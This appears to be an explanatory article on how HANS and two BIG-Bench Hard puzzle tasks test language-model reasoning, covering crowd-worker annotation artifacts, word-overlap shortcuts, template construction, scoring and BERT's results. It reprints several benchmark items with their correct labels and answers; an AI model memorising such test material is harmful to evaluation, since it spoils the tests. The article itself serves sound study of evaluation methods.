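# HANS, temporal-sequence puzzles and object-tracking tasks: how these tests of language-model reasoning work and what they measure

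## What the three tests ask, and the terms needed

HANS, temporal-sequence puzzles and shuffled-object puzzles test reasoning in language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Each test consists of short English texts, each with a question that has one right answer, so a computer can mark the replies. In HANS, which comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In a temporal-sequence puzzle, it must work out when in the day a person was free to do something. In a shuffled-object puzzle, it must work out who holds what after a series of swaps.

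In one pair from HANS, the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor." The second does not follow from the first, because the actor paid the doctor. But every word of the second also occurs in the first, so a solver that compared only the words would answer that it follows.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reprints an example of each of the other two tests. In the temporal-sequence puzzle, Emily woke at 1pm and went to the museum at some point before it closed at 7pm. Witnesses saw her at the library from 2pm to 4pm, at a film until 5pm, at the airport until 6pm and in a clothes shop until 7pm. She must have gone to the museum between 1pm and 2pm, because the rest of her time is accounted for.

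In the swap puzzle, Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. The first swap gives Alice the pink ball and Claire the yellow one. Bob then gets the pink ball from Alice and ends with the yellow one after swapping with Claire.

A careful person with a pencil can answer all three tests correctly. It is easier to check whether a model's answers are correct than to determine whether it reached them by the same reasoning as that person.

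### Inference, labels and ways of testing a model

HANS tests natural-language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true. Many papers call this task recognizing textual entailment. The task usually has three labels. *Entailment* means that the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* means that it makes the hypothesis false, and *neutral* means that it does neither.

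The task appealed to researchers because it seemed to isolate understanding. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued that the only hard problem a system must solve in this task is working out what sentences mean, including tense, belief, quantity and what each pronoun refers to.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into non-entailment because it was often unclear which of the two applied. Their example is the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge." The actor may have helped the judge too, which would make the pair neutral, but an ordinary reader takes the premise to suggest that he didn't, which points towards contradiction.

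Researchers prepare models for such tests by fine-tuning or by prompting. Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples. For example, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a leading language model of 2019 already trained on a huge body of text, on several hundred thousand labelled sentence pairs before testing it on HANS. In prompting, the tester leaves the model unchanged and only puts instructions, and perhaps a few solved examples, into its input.

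*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) compares two styles of prompt that recur throughout this literature. An answer-only prompt is a direct request for the answer, so the reply to the swap puzzle would be just "yellow ball". A chain-of-thought prompt puts worked examples with written-out reasoning before the question, and the model then writes its own reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On the swap puzzle, those steps would list who holds which ball after each trade.

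A score should be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing at random among the allowed answers. Chance is 50% on HANS, 25% on a free-time puzzle with four options, 33% on a swap puzzle with three objects and about 14% on one with seven. A score of 40% is therefore well above chance on the seven-object puzzle but below chance on HANS.

### How crowd workers left clues in the training data

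A model that learns NLI from examples needs many of them, and from 2015 researchers paid people online to write them. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) described one such dataset, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. They wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became the hypotheses for entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. The instructions gave the example of two dogs running through a field, for which a worker could write that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (possible), or that the pets are sitting on a couch (false).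 The finished corpus has 570,152 pairs.

Captions are simple sentences, and SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues therefore built MultiNLI (MNLI) in the same way but with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the September 11 attacks. Their 387 workers produced about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Most models in the HANS literature learned the task from MNLI.

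The labels in both sets are sound. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of some 57,000 pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of the pairs. The problem was how people write when they have to produce many sentences on demand. Most captions describe somebody doing something, so the quickest way to write a false sentence is to say that the person is asleep or that nobody is there. The quickest way to write a sentence that is only possibly true is to add a motive or an adjective. To write a true one, a worker can replace "dog" with "animal" and leave out the number, as the instructions did.

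In 2018 two groups measured how well these habits predict the label. Both trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Since it never saw a premise, it could not be doing inference, and on data without such clues it should have done no better than always picking the most common label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network that reads the whole sentence.

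| Dataset | Always the commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The network did hardly better than the word counter, which suggests that most of the clues are single words and short phrases. Poliak and colleagues looked for them with a simple ratio. For a word *w* and a label *l*,

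p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

which is the share of the hypotheses containing *w* that carry the label *l*. In their SNLI counts, 108 hypotheses contained "sleeping", and 88% of those were contradictions. "Nobody" occurred in 52, and every one was a contradiction.

They ran the same check on eight other datasets, and in six of the ten the hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label. Some of that success is legitimate. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether someone or something in an event was sentient, and a person can tell without a premise that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't. A hypothesis-only score therefore reflects both knowledge of the world and the writers' habits, though words like "nobody" seem to help only because of those habits.

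To test whether full models, which receive both sentences, use the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three leading NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI, in the genres seen in training, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems right, but the gap could overstate how much the models rely on the clues. On the hard part the clues point to the wrong label by construction, so a model that gives them even modest weight will lose points there. And 72.7% is still about twice the chance level, which no model could reach on those items with the clues alone.

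Later datasets tried to stop models from guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on the dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which people wrote to fool models. But in its two later rounds, RoBERTa, a strong successor of BERT, did little better with the premise than without it. Data with fewer clues is harder, but it does not by itself teach a model to infer.

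### Shortcuts and challenge sets

A shortcut, also called a heuristic, is a rule that often gives the right answer without the computation that the test is meant to require. An example is "answer contradiction if the hypothesis contains *nobody*". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

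Some shortcuts use both sentences, so a hypothesis-only check cannot detect them. Gururangan and colleagues found one in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, presumably because workers wrote them by deleting words. Among neutral and contradictory hypotheses, the share is 0.2%. Since the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis that adds no new word is an entailment about 96% of the time. The rule "entailed if all its words are in the premise" therefore works very well on this dataset, but it gives the wrong answer in the example of the doctor and the actor.

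An ordinary test cannot catch a model that follows the word-matching rule. Researchers usually set aside part of a dataset for testing, so the test pairs come from the same workers and instructions as the training pairs and share their regularities. At SNLI's proportions, little more than one test pair in a thousand is an exception to the rule. A model that got every exception wrong would lose about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, too little to notice. A larger test set from the same source would have the same proportion of exceptions. McCoy and colleagues concluded more generally that a test from the same distribution as the training data may not show whether a model has learned the intended task.

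Their remedy was a challenge set, a test set designed so that a named shortcut gives wrong answers on a known part of it. Exceptions that are rare in SNLI make up half of the test. HANS does this for three word-matching rules, using sentences generated from templates. Its name stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems and recalls Clever Hans, a horse. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* recounts that the horse's apparent feats of intellect relied on cues its handler gave unintentionally.

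Language researchers were already using such collections, called test suites, in the 1990s, and returned to them after a lull of a couple of decades, according to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018). *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reports that Stephan Oepen and Klaus Netter argued in 1995 that test suites and collections of natural text should be used together, since a suite gives control and systematic coverage while natural text shows what a system will meet in practice.

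Templates give researchers control over the test sentences but make them sound less natural. It is also debatable whether a system ought to do well on cases chosen for their difficulty. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* suggests giving people the same items for comparison, which McCoy and colleagues did.

### Where the two puzzles come from

The free-time and swap puzzles both began as tasks in BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, a collection of 204 tasks. By Kearns's account, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed to the benchmark. Its tasks range from biology and physics to logic puzzles and social bias.

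In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues cut this collection down to BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Suzgun's team removed tasks that had more than three subtasks, had fewer than 103 examples, lacked scores from human raters, or could not be marked by a program using multiple choice or exact match. A final filter, which gave the set its name, removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, leaving 23 tasks.

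Papers disagree about the size of BBH, mostly because the swap task and a task about putting things in order each come in versions with different numbers of objects. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) counts each version separately and arrives at 27 tasks. The versions also help explain the total of 6,511 questions. Most tasks have 250 questions, but these two have 750 each, and three others have fewer than 200.

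The "Hard" in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) meant hard for the models of 2022 when testers asked for the answer alone. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Suzgun and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex model, given chain-of-thought prompts, outscored the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. By the time *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced each task with a harder one, leading models were scoring above 90% on BBH.

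None of the filters took into account how a model might reach a right answer. This is the main difference between HANS and the two puzzles, and it affects what their scores can show. HANS starts from particular shortcuts and includes items written to make them fail, so a model that keeps calling the doctor-and-actor kind of pair an entailment is behaving as the word-matching rule predicts. Suzgun and colleagues picked the puzzles because models did badly on them. A wrong answer about Emily's afternoon may come from a misread time, an overlooked witness or a guess, and the score doesn't distinguish them. A right answer is ambiguous too, because *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* notes that some BBH items can be solved by shortcuts, and the puzzles would have to be searched for them.

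## How HANS makes three shortcuts fail

Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so a solver that matches words will call all 30,000 pairs entailments and get exactly half of them wrong. McCoy and colleagues divided word matching into three rules, each stricter than the one before. A solver using the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailed" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in any order. The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to form an unbroken stretch of the premise. The constituent heuristic further requires that stretch to be a complete phrase or clause, which linguists call a constituent.

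Each rule gives the right answer on some pairs and the wrong one on others that look much the same:

| Heuristic | A pair on which it succeeds | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
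| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." → "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

The rules are nested, because a complete clause of the premise is always an unbroken stretch of it, and an unbroken stretch contains only words of the premise. "The actor slept" therefore fits all three rules. "The lawyer danced" fits only the lexical overlap and subsequence rules, because the premise divides into "the senator near the lawyer" and "danced", so "the lawyer danced" is not a phrase in it. "The lawyer visited the doctors" fits only the lexical overlap rule.

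Because the three rules are nested, a model that follows only the lexical overlap rule will fail all three parts of HANS. A low score on the constituent part therefore doesn't prove that a model can identify constituents. A model that followed only the constituent rule would fail that part but could do well on the other two.

### Why a model trained on MNLI would learn the rules

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs that fit each rule and counted how many of them were entailments.

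| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The counts are nested like the rules, so the 2,158 include the 1,274, which include the 1,004. Subtracting the subsequence pairs leaves those in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. The rule does less well on these, with 884 pairs for it and 189 against, or 82%, but still far better than guessing among three labels.

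A model may learn little even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could classify all of these correctly with a second shortcut, "answer contradiction if the premise has a negation and the hypothesis has none", and keep the overlap rule for everything else. The second shortcut does not help on HANS, because none of its sentence types depends on the word "not".

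That leaves 128 exceptions in a training set of 392,702 pairs. Some are clear counterexamples. One premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", and its hypothesis makes accuracy a subcategory of consistency instead. In another premise, a woman is chagrined at a magazine column arguing that liberal education reform has been a failure, and the hypothesis is that the reform has been a failure. But, as in SNLI, a model that got every exception wrong would lose hardly any accuracy, so training does very little to correct these errors. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers would have the same shortage of exceptions, because they are rare even in MNLI, which draws on many genres.

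These counts show that the rules would help a model in training, but not that a model will learn them. Only about 0.6% of the training pairs fit the strict overlap rule, so a model that relies on overlap probably learned a looser rule, such as "the more words the sentences share, the likelier the entailment". Results on HANS don't distinguish the strict rule from the loose one, because the overlap in HANS is always complete.

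McCoy and colleagues had a second reason to expect models to use these rules, based on how different models process a sentence. Some models of the time ignored word order, which suits the lexical overlap rule. Others processed words from left to right and might well come to rely on unbroken stretches of the sentence. A third kind received each sentence already divided into phrases and clauses, which makes constituents easy to match.

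### From a template to a test item

To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence patterns with gaps for a program to fill with words. Each of the three heuristics has ten patterns, called subcases, and the hypothesis follows from the premise in five of the ten. The program generated 1,000 premise-hypothesis pairs for each subcase, or 30,000 in all.

One pattern for the subsequence heuristic is

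The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

N₁ and N₂ stand for nouns, P for a preposition and V for a verb that needs no object. Suppose the program draws "lawyer" for N₁, "by" for P, "actor" for N₂ and "ran" for V. The premise becomes "The lawyer by the actor ran." The program then copies N₂ and V into the hypothesis, which becomes "The actor ran." Every pair built from this pattern has the label non-entailment, because the subject of the verb in the premise is always N₁. Nobody has to judge the finished pairs.

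Suppose the premise is "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis is "The actor ran". A solver that follows the overlap rule finds "the", "actor" and "ran" in the premise and answers "entailed". A solver that looks for unbroken stretches gives the same answer, because "the actor ran" appears word for word in the premise. To answer correctly, a solver has to work out that "by the actor" only describes where the lawyer was, and that it was the lawyer who ran.

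Most subcases come in several versions. For example, the descriptive phrase may attach to the subject in one version and to the object in another. *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhou and Tan, 2021) uses 118 templates, about four for each subcase. The released file labels each pair with its heuristic, subcase and template, so a tester can trace a low score to the kind of sentence that caused it.

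Researchers can also test for this shortcut without templates. McCoy and colleagues contrast their method with a 2018 test by Aakanksha Naik and colleagues, who added "and true is true" to the hypotheses of existing MNLI pairs. This lowers the share of words in common without changing the right answer, so a model that changes its answer must have been relying on something other than meaning. HANS instead keeps the overlap complete while the right answer changes.

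McCoy and colleagues placed three controls on the material, the first of which was to keep the hypotheses plausible. If a premise were about a student reading a book, a solver could use the hypothesis-only shortcut again, rejecting "The book read the student" without looking at the premise because books don't read. They therefore drew most of their nouns and verbs from a vocabulary in which any noun can plausibly be the subject of any verb, or the object of any verb that takes one. As a result, many HANS sentences describe doctors, senators and actors seeing, helping or recommending one another. Where a template needed other words, they chose them by hand.

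A second control addresses grammar that might be missing from a model's training data. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail that the doctor believed the lawyer, but seeing why requires knowing that a whole clause can follow "believed". A model could not fairly be expected to know this if its training data used the verb only in sentences like "I believed the man". McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant constructions.

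The remaining control keeps the three parts of HANS separate. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is an unbroken stretch of its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence part is a constituent of its premise. Without this control, a tester could not tell which of the nested rules an item tests.

### What the subcases ask of a solver

These are examples of the fifteen subcases in which the hypothesis does not follow:

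| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Why it does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Subject and object have changed places |
| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | The judge did the seeing |
| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | The actors did the calling |
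| | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | The doctors saw both groups |
| | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | The managers did the helping |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | They may have heard the news from someone else |
| | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | The managers did the shouting |
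| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | The secretary did the seeing |
| | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | Someone else paid the senators |
| | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | "The doctors" goes with "arrived" |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | "Unless" leaves it open |
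| | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | They resigned only on a condition |
| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | The tourists may be wrong |
| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | "Or" requires only one of the two |
| | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | What is probable may not have happened |

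In the first ten, the solver has to work out who did what to whom. In the last five, that is obvious, and the answer depends on what one word, such as "unless", "said" or "probably", implies about the clause next to it.

Many of these subcases have a close counterpart among the entailed ones. "The authors were supported by the tourists" does entail that the tourists supported the authors, so a solver that assumes passive premises never entail anything will get this case wrong. In the constituent part, the label can depend on one word. Changing "probably" to "certainly", "or" to "and", or "said" to "remembered" makes the clause follow from the premise. Zhou and Tan wrote an explanation for each template. For a premise beginning "if the psychologists ran", they explain that we do not know whether the psychologists ran, and for one beginning "though the president voted", that "though" suggests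 the vote happened.

Three of the subsequence subcases use garden-path sentences, whose opening words lead a reader to expect the wrong structure. In "The senators paid in the office danced", most readers first take "paid" as something the senators did, and have to go back when they reach "danced". The sentence means that the senators who were paid in the office danced. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", the missing comma makes it look as if the actors presented the doctors. "The managers heard the secretary resigned" is a milder example. McCoy and Linzen had already tested one subsequence subcase on its own in a pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018).

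People also misread garden-path sentences. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Kiel Christianson and colleagues in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". When asked whether Jerry had played the violin, some answered yes. An answer that fits the subsequence heuristic on HANS items of this kind therefore isn't evidence that a model reads differently from a person.

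### Scoring three labels as two

McCoy and colleagues score a model trained on MNLI's three labels by taking the label it gives the highest probability and counting both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Later work has kept this rule. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), for example, applied it when using HANS to study whether a formal representation of sentence meaning helps with inference.

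An alternative to using the model's top label is to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities and compare the sum with entailment. If a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, its top label is entailment, but adding the other two gives non-entailment 60% and reverses the answer. McCoy and colleagues tried this and found little difference, because their models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. Merging neutral and contradiction in the training data also gave similar results.

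Merging does change what a guesser can expect. A solver that picks one of the three labels at random says "entailment" a third of the time, so it gets 33% of the entailed pairs right. On the others, two of its three possible answers count as correct, and it gets 67%. HANS has equal numbers of both, so its overall score is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ½. Several other solvers that understand nothing end up at the same total:

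| Solver | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows any of the three heuristics, on that heuristic's part of HANS | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin between the two HANS labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks one of the three MNLI labels at random | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Always answers "neutral" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

An overall HANS score is thus hard to interpret on its own, and McCoy and colleagues report the two halves separately. A model that guesses randomly among three labels would score about 67% on the non-entailed pairs, because both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as correct. A score of 60% is therefore below chance, even though it is above 50%. Merging the two labels also gives full credit to a model that answers "contradiction" when the premise leaves the matter open, as with the judges who resigned or the athletes who saw the author.

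### How well people do

To find out whether HANS is too hard, McCoy and colleagues gave part of it to people. They sorted the pairs into 114 categories by template version and key word, so "believed" and "assumed" fell into different categories. They took 20 pairs from each category and asked five Mechanical Turk workers to judge each pair. In total, they collected 11,400 judgements from 200 workers, who were paid two dollars each.

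Each worker also answered ten control questions, five in which the premise and hypothesis were the same sentence and five in which the hypothesis negated the premise. McCoy and colleagues discarded the answers of the 105 workers, out of 200, who got at least one of these wrong. Those workers had spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each pair, compared with 8.9 seconds for the other 95.

The 95 workers were right 76% of the time. Workers from the same marketplace had reached 92% on MNLI in an earlier study by Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman, so HANS is harder for people too. Three linguists who didn't know the project (two graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher) scored 97%, with each judging one pair from every category. Their result suggests that the labels are mostly correct and that a careful reader can work them out, though three linguists are a small and unusual sample.

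McCoy and colleagues put more weight on how the crowd workers' errors divided between the labels. The workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others. If they had been matching words, they would have done far better on the entailed pairs, so the three heuristics are unlikely to explain their errors overall. Inattention might explain them, since people who knew half of the answers and guessed the rest at random would average 75% on both labels. The similar totals could also hide opposite biases in different subcases, and the violin experiment gives some reason to expect a bias towards entailment on the garden-path sentences. The 76% is probably best read as the accuracy of hurried readers, and the 97% as the accuracy that is possible on these sentences.

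### A disputed label: "before"

One HANS example labeled as entailment has the premise "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" and the hypothesis "The actor slept." However, the word "before" does not guarantee that the event named after it took place. For example, if a man defused a bomb before it exploded, the bomb did not explode.

Semanticists have long known this. In *NPI licensing in temporal clauses*, a paper about where words like "ever" can occur, Condoravdi (2010) recognizes both veridical readings of "before", on which the event in its clause happened, and non-veridical ones, on which it need not have. Krifka, in *Before and After without Coercion*, proposes that "A before B" means only that A is the case when B has not been the case. On this account, it is a conversational implicature that B comes later, which means that listeners normally infer it but it isn't part of the literal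 meaning. Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) still describe the meaning of "before" and "after" clauses as subject to much debate.

If Krifka is right, the HANS label is wrong as a matter of strict logic. But it is defensible by the standard of NLI data, which crowd workers wrote and labelled by ordinary understanding. An ordinary reader told that the senator ran before the actor slept will assume that the actor slept. The label is still awkward, because McCoy and colleagues merged neutral with contradiction precisely so that such informal inferences would not affect the labels. Merging doesn't help with "before", because the choice between entailment and non-entailment depends on the informal inference.

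The disputed pair belongs to a subcase of 1,000 pairs in which a clause follows a word such as "before" or "because". Since "because" does guarantee that its clause is true, the dispute affects fewer than 1,000 pairs, which is under 3.3% of HANS and under a fifth of the 5,000 entailed pairs in the constituent part. It doesn't affect the garden-path sentences that begin with "before", since their hypotheses depend on misreading the grammar, whatever "before" means.

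Any labelling error here would also favour the models that HANS was designed to detect. A word-matching model labels these pairs as entailments, which HANS counts as correct. If the true label were non-entailment, the model's score would be lower, so the evidence against it doesn't depend on the disputed items.

Other datasets generated by programs have had the same problem. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese set of inference problems about time, reports a manual check of 100 test items. All the labels were as intended, but some were debatable because the interpretation depended on the speaker and the context. The paper keeps those labels because each is correct on at least one possible reading, and the same argument would apply to "before".

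### What templates gain and lose

Two HANS sentences can differ in one word and have opposite labels, so a tester can tell fairly exactly what a model has missed. Text collected from newspapers or crowd workers rarely contains such pairs, and people would have to label each one.

The sentences are odd, however, and few people would ever say "The tourists by the actor recommended the authors." McCoy and colleagues relied on their choice of words to keep the sentences plausible. This ensures that tourists are the kind of people who might recommend someone, but it can't make the whole sentence sound natural. The *Jamp* team read all their generated test sentences and removed about 40%, some because they described implausible situations and others because they were ungrammatical. English professions and simple verbs probably lead to fewer grammatical errors than Japanese verb forms.

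Templates also make a test look larger than it is, because a model that gets one pair from a template right will often get most of the others right. If the 30,000 pairs in HANS were independent, the standard error of a score near 50% would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. If a model treated every pair from a template alike, the effective sample size would be 118, the number of templates, and the standard error would be about 4.6 points. A two-point difference between two models on HANS may therefore come from a handful of sentence patterns.

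A more serious worry is that a model might fail on HANS because the sentences are unfamiliar, whether or not it relies on word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) tested this by comparing two sets of non-entailed pairs with high overlap, one from HANS and one from MNLI's evaluation data. In the MNLI pairs, more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Models fine-tuned on MNLI scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. The paper cautions that some of the drop may come from features of HANS that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably", which a model must understand to do well on HANS.

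The warning is fair, but the MNLI pairs may be too easy. At 80% overlap, a ten-word hypothesis can still contain a word that isn't in the premise, and that word can be "not" or "nobody", which reveals the label. Negation also accounted for half of the exceptions that McCoy and colleagues found in the training data. A model could do well on such pairs and still rely on word overlap when a pair contains no negation.

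The entailed half of HANS helps separate the two explanations because it also contains passives, relative clauses and introductory adverbs, in the same stilted style. A model that merely has trouble with the sentences should make mistakes on both halves, while one that falls back on matching words when the grammar is unfamiliar should make nearly all of its mistakes on the non-entailed half.

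## HANS scores of models trained on entailment data

McCoy and colleagues first ran HANS on four models, all trained on MNLI, and nearly all of the mistakes were on the non-entailed half. They picked three of the models expecting each to favour a particular rule: the Decomposable Attention model (DA), which ignores word order; ESIM, a recurrent network that processes each sentence word by word; and SPINN, which combines words into phrases by following a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The fourth model, BERT, was the only one that had already been trained on a large body of other text.

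These are the percentages of correct answers, with HANS split into its six parts:

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Lexical overlap, non-entailed | Subsequence, non-entailed | Constituent, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
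| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

DA does not receive word order, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" are the same input to it, and it could hardly have scored better on many of these pairs. ESIM does receive word order but scored no higher, so it apparently did not use it here.

The parse tree seems to have helped SPINN a little. With the tree, SPINN never combines "the lawyer danced" into a unit in "The senator near the lawyer danced", and its 6% on the subsequence part was the best of the four models. SPINN also scored lowest on the entailed constituent pairs, as expected if it is less prone to label any clause in the premise as entailed.

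### BERT's scores by subcase

Many HANS subcases have a counterpart with the opposite label. Putting BERT's scores on the two next to each other shows how well it distinguished them:

| Kind of sentence | Correct when the hypothesis follows | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passive premise, active hypothesis | 100% | 0% |
| Two objects joined by "and" | 77% | 39% |
| Clause after a word like "because" or like "if" | 100% | 50% |
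| Clause after a verb like "remembered" or like "said" | 99% | 22% |
| Clause after an adverb like "certainly" or like "probably" | 100% | 8% |
| Two clauses joined by "and" or by "or" | 100% | 1% |
| Main clause beside one with "although" or with "unless" | 100% | 0% |

BERT's best result on the non-entailed half was the 50% on clauses after "if" and "unless". This reflects some sensitivity to those words, since BERT accepted nearly every clause after "because". But it got 0% when the hypothesis was the other clause, as in "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced." The 39% on "and" overstates how well BERT told the two cases apart, because it also rejected 23% of the "and" pairs that do follow. It also got 0% on the simplest subcase, in which the subject and object change places.

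BERT's scores on the fifteen entailed subcases average 98.0%, and those on the fifteen others average 12.1%. As all the subcases are the same size, the overall score is

(98.0 + 12.1) / 2 ≈ 55%.

BERT labeled about 93% of the pairs as entailed, whereas random guessing would label about half that way. Its answers were very consistent, and most of them followed the word-matching rule, even though its accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

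### Is the data or the model to blame?

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. They cite a 2019 study by Yoav Goldberg in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT therefore probably had the information it needed for the swapped pairs, but MNLI had almost no examples showing that this information matters for entailment. Model design also matters, since SPINN learned slightly more than DA and ESIM from the same pairs.

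To test their explanation, they retrained all four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty subcases as HANS, none of which appeared in HANS itself. BERT now scored 100% on every part of HANS, SPINN at least 90%, and ESIM at least 99%, so ESIM's design had already been adequate. Only DA still did badly, scoring 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

The models might simply have memorized the templates, however. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty subcases and testing the models on those six. In the following cases, they left out both versions of a subcase together:

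| Subcase left out of training | BERT, when the hypothesis follows | BERT, when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap part) | 100% | 97% |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap part) | 100% | 84% |
| Adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably" | 96% | 84% |
| Clause after "remembered" or "said" | 43% | 98% |
| Clause after "because" or "unless" | 3% | 100% |
| Main clause beside "although" or "unless" | 97% | 17% |

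The first three rows show real transfer. BERT mostly handled "certainly" and "probably" correctly, although none of the new labelled pairs contained either word. It had presumably learned their meanings in its earlier training, and learned from the other new pairs to stop accepting every clause. The 100% on "unless" doesn't show the same understanding, because BERT was now rejecting nearly every clause that followed "unless" or "because", including 97% of the "because" clauses, which it should have accepted.

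The same problem is clearer with passives. When McCoy and colleagues left only the entailed passives out of the new pairs, BERT got 0% on them. It also got 0% on the non-entailed passives in another run, where they left out only those. In each run, all the passives among the new pairs had the same label, and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise always goes with that label.

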